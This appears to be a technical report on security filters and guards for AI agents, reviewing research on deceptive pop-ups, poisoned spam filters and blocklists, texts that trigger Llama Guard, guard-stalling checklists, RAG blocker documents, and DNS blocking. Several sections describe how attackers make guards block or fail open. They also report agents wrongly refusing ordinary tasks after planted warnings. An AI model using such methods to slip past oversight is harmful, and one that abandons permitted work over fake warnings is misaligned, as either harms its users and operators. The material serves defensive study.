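An agent counted as compromised if it typed something into the fake sign-in form, granted the permission or requested the file. Without a defence, the computer-use agent was compromised in 92.0% of runs and the browser-use agent in 89.3%. The larger version of WARD lowered these figures only to 91.5% and 87.0%. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, so leading commercial agents might be harder to trick.

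By contrast, WARD reduced compromise to 0% with both agents on VPI-Bench, an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious instruction openly. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who used the defence's feedback to rewrite each pop-up for up to ten rounds. Compromise then averaged about 92% across all the defences they tested, with either agent.

### DeAction's 43 false alarms

The researchers also tested each defence on harmless pages from ten websites, using one clean page and one page with a cookie banner from each. They ran every page three times, for a total of 60 runs per defence and agent. None of the detectors that examine page content raised an alarm, but a guard called DeAction raised one in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and in 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

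*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeAction, which checks the agent's next action instead of the page. It uses a language model to judge whether the action serves the user's task. DeAction stopped more of the deceptive pop-ups than WARD did, because clicking "allow notifications" has little to do with finding a cheap television.

Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version of DeAction when they measured its 72% false-alarm rate, which would make most guards useless. They replaced its language model with the small Qwen3-VL-8B and ended each run at the first alarm. In the original design, DeAction sends the agent an explanation of the alarm, and the agent then proposes a different action, up to three times.

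The corrections make a large difference. Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that people had labelled. When it ran on GPT-5.1 Instant, 73.4% of its alarms were correct, and the published figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the acceptable actions. If every alarm ended the task, and errors were independent, an agent would have only a 6% chance of completing ten acceptable actions.

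But when agents used this version on harmless computer tasks, with corrections, they completed about as many as before:

| Agent | Tasks completed without DeAction | Tasks completed with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The published results don't include margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance. DeAction also slows the agent down. In tests that included harmless tasks and attacks, its checks took about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step.

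### What the retrained WARD learned

Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger version of WARD further on their own attack pages. To measure false alarms, they made harmless versions of the pop-ups by replacing the instruction with a legitimate notice and removing the harmful destination. They also tried harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench:

| Measure | Computer-use agent, before | Computer-use agent, after | Browser-use agent, before | Browser-use agent, after |
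|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector had probably learned to recognise pop-ups rather than attacks. The researchers describe training it on attack pages and don't mention adding harmless pop-ups. If every pop-up in the new training set was malicious, flagging all pop-ups was the easiest way to classify them correctly. The screenshots contained few other clues, because the researchers had designed the visible text to look ordinary.

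The VPI-Bench results help to test this explanation. A detector that had merely memorised the new attack pages should have let through VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups, but the retrained WARD flagged more than 40% of them. The test isn't fully independent, because the researchers had taken the screenshots for three of their ten websites from VPI-Bench.

The detector can't have been reacting only to the presence of a pop-up, or it would have flagged nearly all of them. With the browser-use agent, false alarms were much more common on the new benchmark's pop-ups than on VPI-Bench's, so the detector had probably also learned some details of the new pages. Alternatively, the extra training may have made it more likely to flag any page. Results for pages without a pop-up could settle this, but Zhang and colleagues give none for the retrained version.

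The 0% compromise rate may also overstate how well the detector resists attacks. The main text doesn't mention keeping some attack pages out of the training set for testing, and the researchers report no new adaptive attacks on the retrained detector.

Harmless pop-ups are so common that these false alarms would seriously disrupt an agent's work. Suppose an agent meets ten of them during a task and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with the original WARD and over 99% with the retrained version, even at its lower false-alarm rate of 38.9%.

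Adding harmless pop-ups to the extra training would probably reduce the false alarms, but the detector might then miss more attacks. A genuine notice that a session has expired can look exactly like a fake one. They differ in where the button leads, which a screenshot doesn't show.

### Scam addresses in generated code

AI-written code can have the same problem, since a program that contacts a scam service may look just like one that contacts an honest service. In November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT that sent his cryptocurrency wallet's private key to a scammer's address.

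In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had language models write programming requests based on the contents of known scam sites, then gave these requests to four models released in 2024. Of the resulting programs, 4.2% contained a malicious address. They then selected 1,377 requests that had produced such an address with all four models and that human reviewers considered ordinary developer requests. On this deliberately hard set, seven models from 2025 produced malicious addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of the requests.

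General guard models caught few of these programs. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard detected at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service detected none of 3,452 programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 291 (8.4%). Llama Guard 3 also flagged 88 of the 1,377 requests (6.4%). Some of those flags may be defensible because about a quarter of the requests named a scam site, though the person asking might not have known it was one.

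These guards check for categories of harmful content, such as violence, fraud and malware, but the code usually contains no sign that an address belongs to a scammer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend extracting every address from the finished code and checking it with an outside service, such as Google Safe Browsing, before the user receives the code. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to verify each address was less effective, reducing the share of its programs that were malicious from 50.0% to 29.4%.

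An outside check makes sense because it uses information that the code doesn't contain, but the study can't show how accurate it would be. The researchers counted an address as malicious if any of three outside services flagged it, so together those services would catch every case by definition. The results leave out scams that all three services missed and include harmless addresses that any of them wrongly flagged.

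An outside check inherits these errors, but they are easier to fix than a trained detector's. The operator can see which service flagged the address and ask it to correct the entry. Correcting URLGuard or WARD may require more training, which can cause new errors elsewhere, as it did with WARD.

### What a fair test must report

Refusing more requests can make a model look safer. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of malicious programs, at 12.9%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5. But Gemini's content filter had refused 40% of the requests, while GPT-5's had refused fewer than 2%. Among the programs the models completed, the rates were 22.3% for Gemini and 24.7% for GPT-5, and further analysis found no statistically significant difference between the two. Similarly, a filter can look better by refusing more requests if a test reports only the attacks it stops.

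The harmless material in a test should match the agent's task and include cases that resemble the attacks. A detector of fake sign-in notices should be tested on genuine sign-in notices, permission requests and checks that the user is human, which are harder to classify than cookie banners. A link detector for a shopping agent should be tested on links to small, unfamiliar shops, including some in the languages its users speak. Evaluators should report results on these hard cases separately from results on a sample of everyday traffic, because hard cases alone would overstate how often the filter is wrong in normal use.

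The same agent should also attempt the same harmless tasks with and without the filter. Counting alarms isn't enough because, as DeAction's results show, an alarm that prompts a correction does far less harm than one that ends the task. Tests with weak agents can also understate how much a filter would hurt a strong one. If a filter wrongly stops 10% of tasks at random, an agent that completes 40% of its tasks without the filter will lose only four percentage points, because many of the stopped tasks would have failed anyway, while an agent that completes 90% will lose nine.

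Finally, the results need confidence intervals. The detectors that raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs could still have a false-positive rate well above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 runs without an alarm is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound is about 5%. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes, and what it would mean for an agent that opens 60 harmless pages:

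| Harmless pages tested without an alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | Chance of at least one false alarm in 60 pages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6% |

A detector could thus pass the 60-run test and still interrupt nearly every long task. The 4.9% bound is also too low, because the 60 runs covered only 20 pages, three times each. If a detector returns the same result for a page each time, the repeats add no information, and the bound is about 14%.

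WARD's 7,605 harmless steps are a much larger sample, but they come from only six websites, so they don't show how often WARD would be wrong on other sites. An evaluator limited to 600 page visits will usually learn more from visiting 600 different sites than from visiting 60 sites ten times each.

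## Attacks that make filters block harmless material

Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. They can poison a filter by feeding it false reports or misleading examples, so that it learns wrong verdicts. Or they can leave the filter unchanged and plant text that sets it off, as a faint "David Mayer" in a picture did with ChatGPT.

Some attackers want to suppress particular information, such as a competitor's bid or a restaurant's bad reviews. Others want the filter's owner to switch it off, which may happen if it blocks enough harmless material. The attacker's other messages then get through.

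### How spam taught a filter to reject ordinary mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free e-mail filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes learns from messages already marked as spam or legitimate. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

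The program classifies a new message as legitimate, spam or "unsure" by combining the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words.

The attacker sends the victim spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. The victim correctly marks it as spam and retrains the filter, which raises the scores of those words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing "invoice", the score is 0.83. A common word that occurs in 300 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones rises only from 0.23 to 0.28, so the attack works mainly through rarer words. (This invented example leaves out an adjustment that SpamBayes makes for words it has seldom seen.)

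The researchers tested the attack on a public collection of real e-mails, using 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Each attack message contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack messages built from an ordinary English dictionary worked less well because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings.

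The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each attack message was very long. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A limit on message length would have hindered the attack, though Nelson and colleagues say an attacker could adapt to such checks.

An attacker who wants to block one message needs far fewer words. In the researchers' example, a dishonest contractor sends the victim spam that mentions rival companies, their products and their staff, so that the filter rejects the rivals' bids. The researchers tested this attack on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

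### Testing each example before the filter learns from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before accepting a new training message, it trains a small filter on 20 known messages, once with the new message and once without, and compares the errors on 50 others. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if the message adds too many errors on average.

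In the test, each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The researchers call this experiment preliminary.

The defence failed against attacks that target one particular message. Such an attack makes the filter misclassify a future e-mail, which isn't among the 50 test messages, so the test doesn't reveal the damage.

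A second defence adjusted the cut-offs between the filter's three labels. It stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all the real spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. The owner would have had to sort that mail by hand.

### Attacks on automatic signature generators

Two years earlier, researchers had found the same weakness in signature generators, a defence against worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. A signature generator collects suspicious network traffic, looks for patterns in it, and writes a rule, or signature, to block them. It can react to a new worm faster than a person could, but the rule may take effect before anyone checks it.

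Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to make an automatic signature generator block legitimate traffic on the network it protects. As Nelson and colleagues summarise the attack, one computer first behaves suspiciously enough for a generator called Autograph to treat it as an attacker. The computer then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. The rules Autograph writes from this traffic block real users.

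Chung and Mok argued in a follow-up that testing each new signature on recorded normal traffic, and discarding it if it blocks anything, doesn't solve the problem. They devised two attacks that get past this test when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Such recordings also go out of date, so a signature that blocks a page published this morning will pass a test on last month's traffic.

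Correct labels don't solve the problem either. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) studied an attacker who supplies only real worms but pads them with harmless patterns. If those patterns also occur in normal traffic, the generator may be unable to find a rule that catches the worm without blocking legitimate users.

Very specific rules avoid most false positives, but attackers can exploit them too. One method in Polygraph, another signature generator, blocks traffic only if it contains every pattern that the worm samples share. Newsome and colleagues padded a worm with decoy patterns, which ended up in the signature, so copies without all the decoys got through. In an optimistic scenario for the defender, Polygraph could have stopped the ordinary worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers, but the padded version reached 33%.

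### Getting an innocent site onto a reputation list

Reputation lists also draw on material that attackers can supply. In the simplest attack, someone falsely reports a competitor's address through a form for reporting phishing or posts a false warning about it on social media. Whether this works depends on how carefully the list's operator checks reports.

Requiring several reports before blocking a site mainly protects against honest mistakes. If each reporter is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, three reporters will all be wrong about once in a million cases. But an attacker with three accounts can supply all three reports. If other vendors copy a blocklist entry, one false report may look like several confirmations. Under Italy's Piracy Shield, which doesn't check entries in advance, one dishonest user or stolen account could block an innocent site.

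A more careful attacker plants real evidence, much as Newsome and colleagues' attacker supplied real worms. There are several ways to do this:

- The attacker breaks into a bakery's website and uploads a phishing page. Security companies then correctly detect phishing on the bakery's domain.
- The attacker opens free accounts on a hosting platform and fills them with phishing pages, hoping that a list will block the whole platform.
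- The attacker posts links to malware in the comments on a victim's site, where a detector may count them against the site.
- The attacker writes malware that contacts a harmless domain, hoping that an automated system will list every address the malware uses.

These methods are inferred from how lists and detectors work. The phishers who got `statichost.eu` flagged were probably trying to steal passwords, not harm the host, but a saboteur could have taken the same steps. The lists would have reacted the same way, because a phishing page is dangerous whatever its author's motive. An operator therefore can't prevent this kind of sabotage just by checking whether a report is true.

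Redirects might make this kind of attack even easier. The owner of `lastfix.app` suspected that a bad reputation can pass from a domain to the site it redirects to. If so, anyone could damage an innocent site's reputation by redirecting a blocked domain to it.

The damage can outlast the attack. Customers often take months to report a wrong block, as they did at Palo Alto Networks, so a saboteur who leaves a phishing page on a bakery's site for one afternoon might keep the site blocked for months.

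### Limiting the damage from poisoned lists

Narrow blocklist entries are probably the best protection against planted evidence. If a list blocks only the page with the malicious comment, the attacker has achieved little. Rescanning a listed page every few days would also shorten the block after the owner removes the comment.

If the list records who reported each entry and on what evidence, an operator who discovers an attack can remove everything the dishonest reporter contributed. Without this record, someone has to investigate each entry separately.

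An agent operator could also adapt the test that Nelson and colleagues designed for spam. Before accepting a new entry, the operator would check which pages from last month's successful tasks the entry would have blocked. An entry for a large blogging platform might match thousands of harmless visits, in which case a person would review it. Penedo and colleagues similarly checked the most frequently matched domains by hand.

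Like the original, the adapted test would protect popular sites much better than obscure ones, where most of the accidental errors already occur. If no agent visited the bakery last month, an entry for its domain would do no measurable damage and would pass the test.

### Short texts that set off Llama Guard

Planted text can make a guard model block harmless material even if nobody has poisoned the model. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) used an automated search to find short texts that make Meta's Llama Guard models classify harmless requests as unsafe. In one experiment, texts of about 30 characters, made up only of English words, caused Llama Guard 3 to reject 97.4% of harmless requests.

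The requests came from three public datasets. Alpaca supplied short general questions, HumanEval supplied programming tasks, and AGIEval supplied mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers tested the texts on requests not used in the search, and the texts still worked.

To carry out this attack, the attacker needs the guard's internal parameters, which Meta publishes for Llama Guard, and a way to insert the text into the victim's prompt template, the fixed wording that a program adds to each request. The researchers suggest that an attacker could exploit a software flaw to change the template, or trick users into adopting a malicious one. An attacker with that much control could often do worse, though a guard that rejects everything may take longer to diagnose than a program that crashes.

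Without the parameters, an attacker can still submit requests and watch the answers. This worked less well, especially against newer models and when the text's position varied:

| Target | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests rejected, text at the end | Harmless requests rejected, text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Parameters | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answers only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
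| GPT-3.5 | Answers only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Answers only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Texts designed to trigger Llama Guard 3 also triggered Llama Guard 2 for 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o for only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more resistant because it reasons better, but they didn't test this.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger than older ones. With the text at a random position, the rejection rate rose from 53.5% for the first version to 79.6% for the second and 83.5% for the third. This may be because developers had made the guard more sensitive to harmful content. Retraining WARD on attacks similarly made it flag harmless pop-ups.

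In tests, two existing defences made the attack less successful, one by randomly altering the request and the other by adding text designed to counteract the attack. But both also made the guard much less accurate. Even without an attack, it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues also poisoned models through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's examples, by pairing harmless requests with refusals. After 10 of these examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. With 20 examples that taught the models to refuse when a particular ordinary sentence appeared, the rates were 77.8% for GPT-3.5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o.

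No published tests of forced false positives seem to cover guard models newer than Llama Guard 3, so it is unclear whether current guards are still this easy to trigger.

### Why agents are more exposed

A chatbot's guard mostly checks what the user and the model have written, while an agent's guard also checks web pages, files and messages from strangers. An attacker may therefore not need to break into anything. Publishing a page or posting a comment is enough if the agent later reads it.

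An attacker gains nothing by making a guard reject the attacker's own page, so the planted text has to make the guard block other material. It can do this in two main ways, by sharing a page with someone else's material, as a comment under an article does, or by remaining in the agent's conversation history, where the guard reads it again at later steps.

A guard that rereads the agent's whole history before every action could do much more damage than one that checks each page separately. Suppose an agent opens 60 pages, and the tenth contains text that sets off the guard. The guard that checks pages separately withholds only that page, while the one that rereads the history may also block the 50 pages after it.

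The Llama Guard results don't show how often the attack would work on web pages. The tested requests were about 100 to 3,000 characters long, and the attack succeeded more often on short ones. Many web pages are far longer, and the attacker usually can't control where the attack text ends up in the guard's input.

Text planted on a page can't trigger a filter that doesn't read the page. Claude Code's domain check, for example, receives only a host name, so a comment on the page can't trigger it, though someone could still poison the list it uses.

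### Stalling the guard instead of fooling it

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They planted text that resembles the guard's own checklist, and the guard worked through the extra items as part of its task. This made the reasoning 13 to 63 times longer across eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Six earlier methods, several of which distract a model with unrelated puzzles, lengthened it by no more than 20%.

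In complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 times the normal time for a desktop agent, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web agent and 148 times for a group of cooperating agents. At 148 times the normal time, a two-second check would take about five minutes. When several agents share one guard, a single planted document can delay all of them.

This attack can cause wrong blocks indirectly by delaying the guard, because an operator will probably set a time limit on the guard's check. If the guard fails closed when time runs out, it blocks even harmless actions. If it fails open, the attacker can get a harmful action through unchecked.

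Zhou and colleagues found no simple fix. Filters placed before the guard missed the planted text because it read like an ordinary safety analysis. More capable guards could do worse because they followed the false checklist more closely.

### Planted documents that stop a system from answering

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the best matches. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, an attacker can add a "blocker" document that makes the model refuse to answer.

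Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, added a single blocker document for each question they wanted to suppress. The model received this document along with four harmless ones. On six small open models, 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered went unanswered, depending on the model and setting. The blockers had no effect on the other questions in the test.

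The stated reason for refusing was sometimes safety and sometimes a lack of information in the documents. A user has little reason to suspect an attack in either case, and a refusal contains no false claim that a fact-checker could catch. Models with higher scores on a published safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they are more likely to refuse.

The attack has practical limits. The attacker must know the question's exact wording and be able to edit the blocker repeatedly while watching the system's answers. The search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new versions of the blocker in each round, or about 5,000 queries to suppress one question, which an operator could notice. Blockers designed for one small model also rarely worked on another, with success rates of 0 to 19%. Blockers designed directly for larger models suppressed three of ten questions on GPT-4o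 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten on GPT-4o.

An easier attack exploits the model's safety training. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted documents that draw the model's attention to an openly harmful request. The model then refuses both that request and the user's harmless question. The attack needed one document per question and no knowledge of how the search worked. In tests on eight models, all now old, and three collections of questions, it suppressed between 25% and 97% of the questions. GPT-4 refused 79% of the questions from one collection but only about 25% from each of the other two.

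Both studies assume that the attacker can get a document into the right collection. This is easy on a customer review site. On the open web, the planted page must also rank high enough in search results for the agent to open it.

### False warnings and cautious agents

Current agents may also stop work because of a fake warning, even without a separate guard. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, gave agents 51 simulated office tasks and planted a notice in the material they had to read. The notice ordered them not to act until a compliance review was finished. It also stated that it came from an unverified outside source, and the official records showed no such restriction.

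Xiao counted the tasks that an agent completed normally but failed when a fake warning was present. Adding an instruction to put caution first raised the share of such tasks from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4, and from 9.8% to 86.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini still completed 96% of the tasks when there was no fake warning, so a test on clean tasks alone would have missed the problem.

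A different instruction told the agents to check a warning against official records or the document's own contents before obeying it. Xiao tested this on two smaller sets of tasks, one about analysing documents and one about publishing them. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed despite the fake warning:

| Model and tasks | Ordinary instructions | Told to be cautious | Told to verify warnings |
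|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, analysis | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, analysis | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, analysis | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Verification did much better than caution, but not much better than the ordinary instructions. On the publishing tasks, two of the three models did slightly worse with verification. Each set had only 15 or 16 tasks, with one run per task, so the small differences could be due to chance.

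The instruction also relied on labels that Xiao attached to each record to show how much the agent should trust its source. A real system would need labels that outsiders can't write. Forging the labels made little difference in the analysis tasks because the agents could look up the official approval status, but an agent reading an unfamiliar website usually has no official record to check.

Another 12 tasks were immune because their tools didn't pass the planted text to the agent. When an agent needs only a few fixed facts, such as a price or a delivery date, an operator can get the same protection by having the tool return only those facts. This would not work for an agent that has to summarise an article.

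### How serious the threat is

The researchers ran all these experiments in systems they controlled. The results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often anyone uses them. Xiao notes that they don't establish a vulnerability in any particular product.

Most attackers will probably prefer other methods, because someone who can get text in front of an agent can also try to steal data or change its answer, which is usually more useful to them than a refusal. On the open web, an agent that can't read one page can often find the same information elsewhere. The threat is more serious where someone benefits from keeping information from the agent and few other sources have it, as with customer complaints, competing bids or news about a person's criminal record.

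A lack of reported cases would also be weak evidence of safety, because a refusal caused by an attacker looks just like an ordinary mistake. An operator could learn more by rerunning the guard on a sample of blocked pages with comments and other text from outsiders removed. If the guard then accepts a page, a person can read the removed text and judge whether somebody planted it to cause the block.

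## ICANN's advice on blocking, applied to agents

Network operators blocked domain names long before AI agents existed, and they had many of the same problems. In May 2025 the security committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, published *SAC127*, a report on blocking through DNS. It updates the committee's advice from 2011 and 2012, according to ICANN's *SSAC has published SAC127*. The committee takes no position on whether any particular block is right. It recommends that anyone who blocks domains understand the technology, follow four principles that limit the damage, and use error codes that let software recognize the block.

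### How a blocked domain looks from outside

*SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), a set of webinar slides about the report, lists three ways a DNS server can block a domain. It can answer that the domain doesn't exist, give the address of a different server, or ignore the request. An agent could easily mistake the first for a misspelled address, the second for a certificate fault and the third for a slow connection.

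The committee warns that people make this mistake too and may try to fix the supposed fault in unsafe ways. Sending users to a different server is a particular problem because that server usually can't prove it is the site they asked for. The browser then shows a certificate warning, and users who see many of these learn to ignore them. An agent that can run commands might likewise turn off certificate checks or switch to another DNS server to repair the supposed fault.

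The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) points out that DNS blocking can't target individual pages or files. A block can also break other domains that depend on the blocked one.

Some blocks affect people in other countries. TorrentFreak's *ICANN’s DNS Blocking Report Presents Three Key Recommendations* describes a court order that required Quad9, a public DNS service, to block certain sites over copyright. The order gave no guidance on key technical questions, so Quad9 blocked the sites worldwide to avoid contempt of court.

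Seizing a domain does even more damage, because it removes the domain for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *When the Tools of Piracy Enforcement Become Infrastructure Threats* describes a 2011 US seizure that mistakenly took down over 84,000 lawful subdomains and labelled them as linked to child exploitation.

A DNS block is also easy to get around. About 21% of users worldwide use public DNS servers, according to Aaron, so a block on their internet provider's server doesn't affect them.

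### Codes that separate a block from a failure

Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, in *RFC 8914*, defined the Extended DNS Error codes that ICANN's committee recommends. The standard dates from 2020. A DNS server can add one of these numbers to its answer, with an optional explanation in words. The last column of this table is an inference about what an agent should do:

| Code | Meaning | Sensible response |
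|---|---|---|
| 15, Blocked | The DNS operator's own security policy forbids the domain | Use another source and report the block |
| 16, Censored | An outside party, such as a court, required the block | Report it, without calling the site dangerous |
| 17, Filtered | The customer asked for this kind of filtering | Refer the user to whoever set up the filter |
| 18, Prohibited | The server doesn't accept requests from this client | Ask the network's administrator |
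| 22, No Reachable Authority | The server couldn't reach the domain's own DNS servers | Retry later |

An attacker on the network can insert a false code if the connection isn't secure, so Kumari and colleagues want software to treat the codes only as diagnostic information. An agent can use a code to explain a failure, but should never take it as permission to bypass a filter.

The codes don't show who blocked the domain or how to report a mistake. *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (Wing, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding this information in machine-readable form. A server could send a number for the reason (1 for malware, 2 for phishing), the name of the organisation responsible, and a phone number or e-mail address for complaints. It could also add a written explanation, such as "malware present for 23 days".

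Wing and colleagues forbid software from basing automated security decisions on the written explanation. This matters especially for agents because a hostile DNS server could put a prompt injection in the explanation. A fetch tool should give the model the number but not the explanation.

Adoption is still limited. Cloudflare's *Extended DNS Error Codes* lists the codes that its public DNS service returns. AdGuard's *Structured DNS Errors (SDE)* describes AdGuard's service as the first public one to support the newer format. Browsers don't display the information, so AdGuard built an extension to demonstrate it. The IETF, which sets internet standards, approved the new format on 23 July 2026 and in September was still preparing it for publication. Its approval notice mentions several vendors that plan to use the format, but says browsers will apparently never show the written explanation.

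Work on the new format had begun by 2020, so its progress isn't evidence that *SAC127* changed anyone's behaviour. There seem to be no figures on how many operators follow the four principles.

Agent operators can build a fetch tool that reads the codes, so they don't have to wait for browsers to do it. The tool may have to send its own DNS requests, since some applications can't see the details of a DNS answer.

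### Rules for an agent's filter

ICANN's committee wrote its advice for governments and network operators. The rules in the right-hand column extrapolate that advice to agents, and ICANN has not endorsed them.

| ICANN's advice | Rule for an agent's filter |
|---|---|
| Determine whether blocking will achieve the objective | Name the harm, and check that the filter covers every route the agent has to the web |
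| Have a clear policy, with defined processes for review and decisions | Record each entry's source, date, evidence and expiry date, and offer a route of appeal |
| Minimise overblocking and collateral damage | Match the narrowest part of the address that covers the threat |
| Don't affect networks or users outside your control | Apply an entry only to your own agents, and don't feed it into shared lists without a check |
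| Use error codes to indicate a block | Return a reason that software can read, and state whether a retry could help |

Applying the first rule can show that a blocklist is the wrong tool. An operator who worries about prompt injections in the comments on news sites would have to block the news sites themselves. A check on the fetch tool also achieves little if the agent can download the same page with `curl`.

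The second rule goes further than ICANN's recommendations, which don't mention expiry dates or, as Plonka and colleagues complained, provenance. Suppose criminals have put a fake login page on a bakery's website. A good entry might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Match | `bakery.example/files/login/` and everything below it |
| Reason | Phishing |
| Source | Vendor feed A, 3 December 2026 |
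| Evidence | Stored screenshot, and the address that receives the passwords |
| Next scan | 10 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 27 December 2026, unless a scan still finds the page |

With this entry, an agent can still look up the bakery's opening hours. A fetch tool can be this precise because it has the full URL, while a DNS filter receives only the domain name.

### The probability at which a block pays

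A filter rarely knows for certain that a page is harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is, C_fp the cost of a wrong block, and C_fn the cost of a missed threat. Blocking the page has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · C_fp, and opening it has an expected cost of *p* · C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

For an agent that holds passwords, a missed threat might do 200 times as much harm as a wrong block, so the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. For an agent that only reads public pages, a missed threat might do five times as much harm, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

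For a flagged link, *p* is the filter's precision in the agent's own traffic. The table applies both thresholds to precision figures from earlier examples. The base rate is 0.1% except in the last row.

| What the operator knows about the link | Probability of harm | Agent with passwords | Agent that only reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | Open | Open |
| Its domain isn't among the million most popular | 0.6% | Block | Open |
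| TraceScope flags it | 3% | Block | Open |
| The illustrative filter flags it | 16% | Block | Open |
| The illustrative filter flags it, at a base rate of 1% | 66% | Block | Block |

In the fourth row, blocking does slightly more harm than good for the agent that only reads. In 100,000 links, the filter's 500 wrong blocks do 500 units of harm, while the 95 attacks it stops would have done 475. The popularity rule is narrowly worth using for the agent with passwords. Its 0.6% figure holds only if the rule catches every harmful link, and if it missed more than a fifth of them, blocking would do more harm than it prevented.

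The first row also applies when a checking service is down, so at these costs even the agent with passwords shouldn't fail closed in an ordinary outage.

The harm values here are invented, and real ones vary from page to page. If a supplier's price list exists nowhere else, losing it might do 20 units of harm instead of 1, which would raise the first agent's threshold to about 9%. The formula also adds up harm page by page, so it underestimates the total when a filter blocks all of a task's sources at once.

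An operator also needs a realistic value for *p*. A classifier's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if about nine in ten links with that score in the agent's own traffic are harmful.

### How broad an entry should be, and how long it should last

The same threshold can help decide whether to block a whole hosting platform. Suppose a platform has 10,000 sites, 100 of which are for phishing, and an agent is equally likely to visit any of the 10,000. The chance of harm on each visit is 1%, which seems to justify blocking the whole platform for the agent with passwords.

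But if the operator has already listed 80 of the phishing sites individually, only 20 remain among the other 9,920 sites. The chance of harm there is 0.2%, which is below both thresholds, so the narrow entries are better for both agents. An operator should therefore calculate the risk from the sites that narrower entries would miss.

Entries also become less reliable with age because owners clean up hacked sites and criminals abandon their pages. Suppose 90% of new entries are correct and half of the harmful pages disappear every ten days. After *t* days, the probability that an entry is still correct is 0.9 · 2^(−*t*/10). It falls below 17% after about 24 days and below 0.5% after about 75 days. The agent that only reads should therefore drop an entry much sooner than the agent with passwords.

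These rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones by rescanning listed pages. A 75-day limit could still make a large difference. At Palo Alto Networks, half the complaints came more than 120 days after detection, so many of those blocks would have ended before anyone complained, unless the detectors had flagged the sites again.

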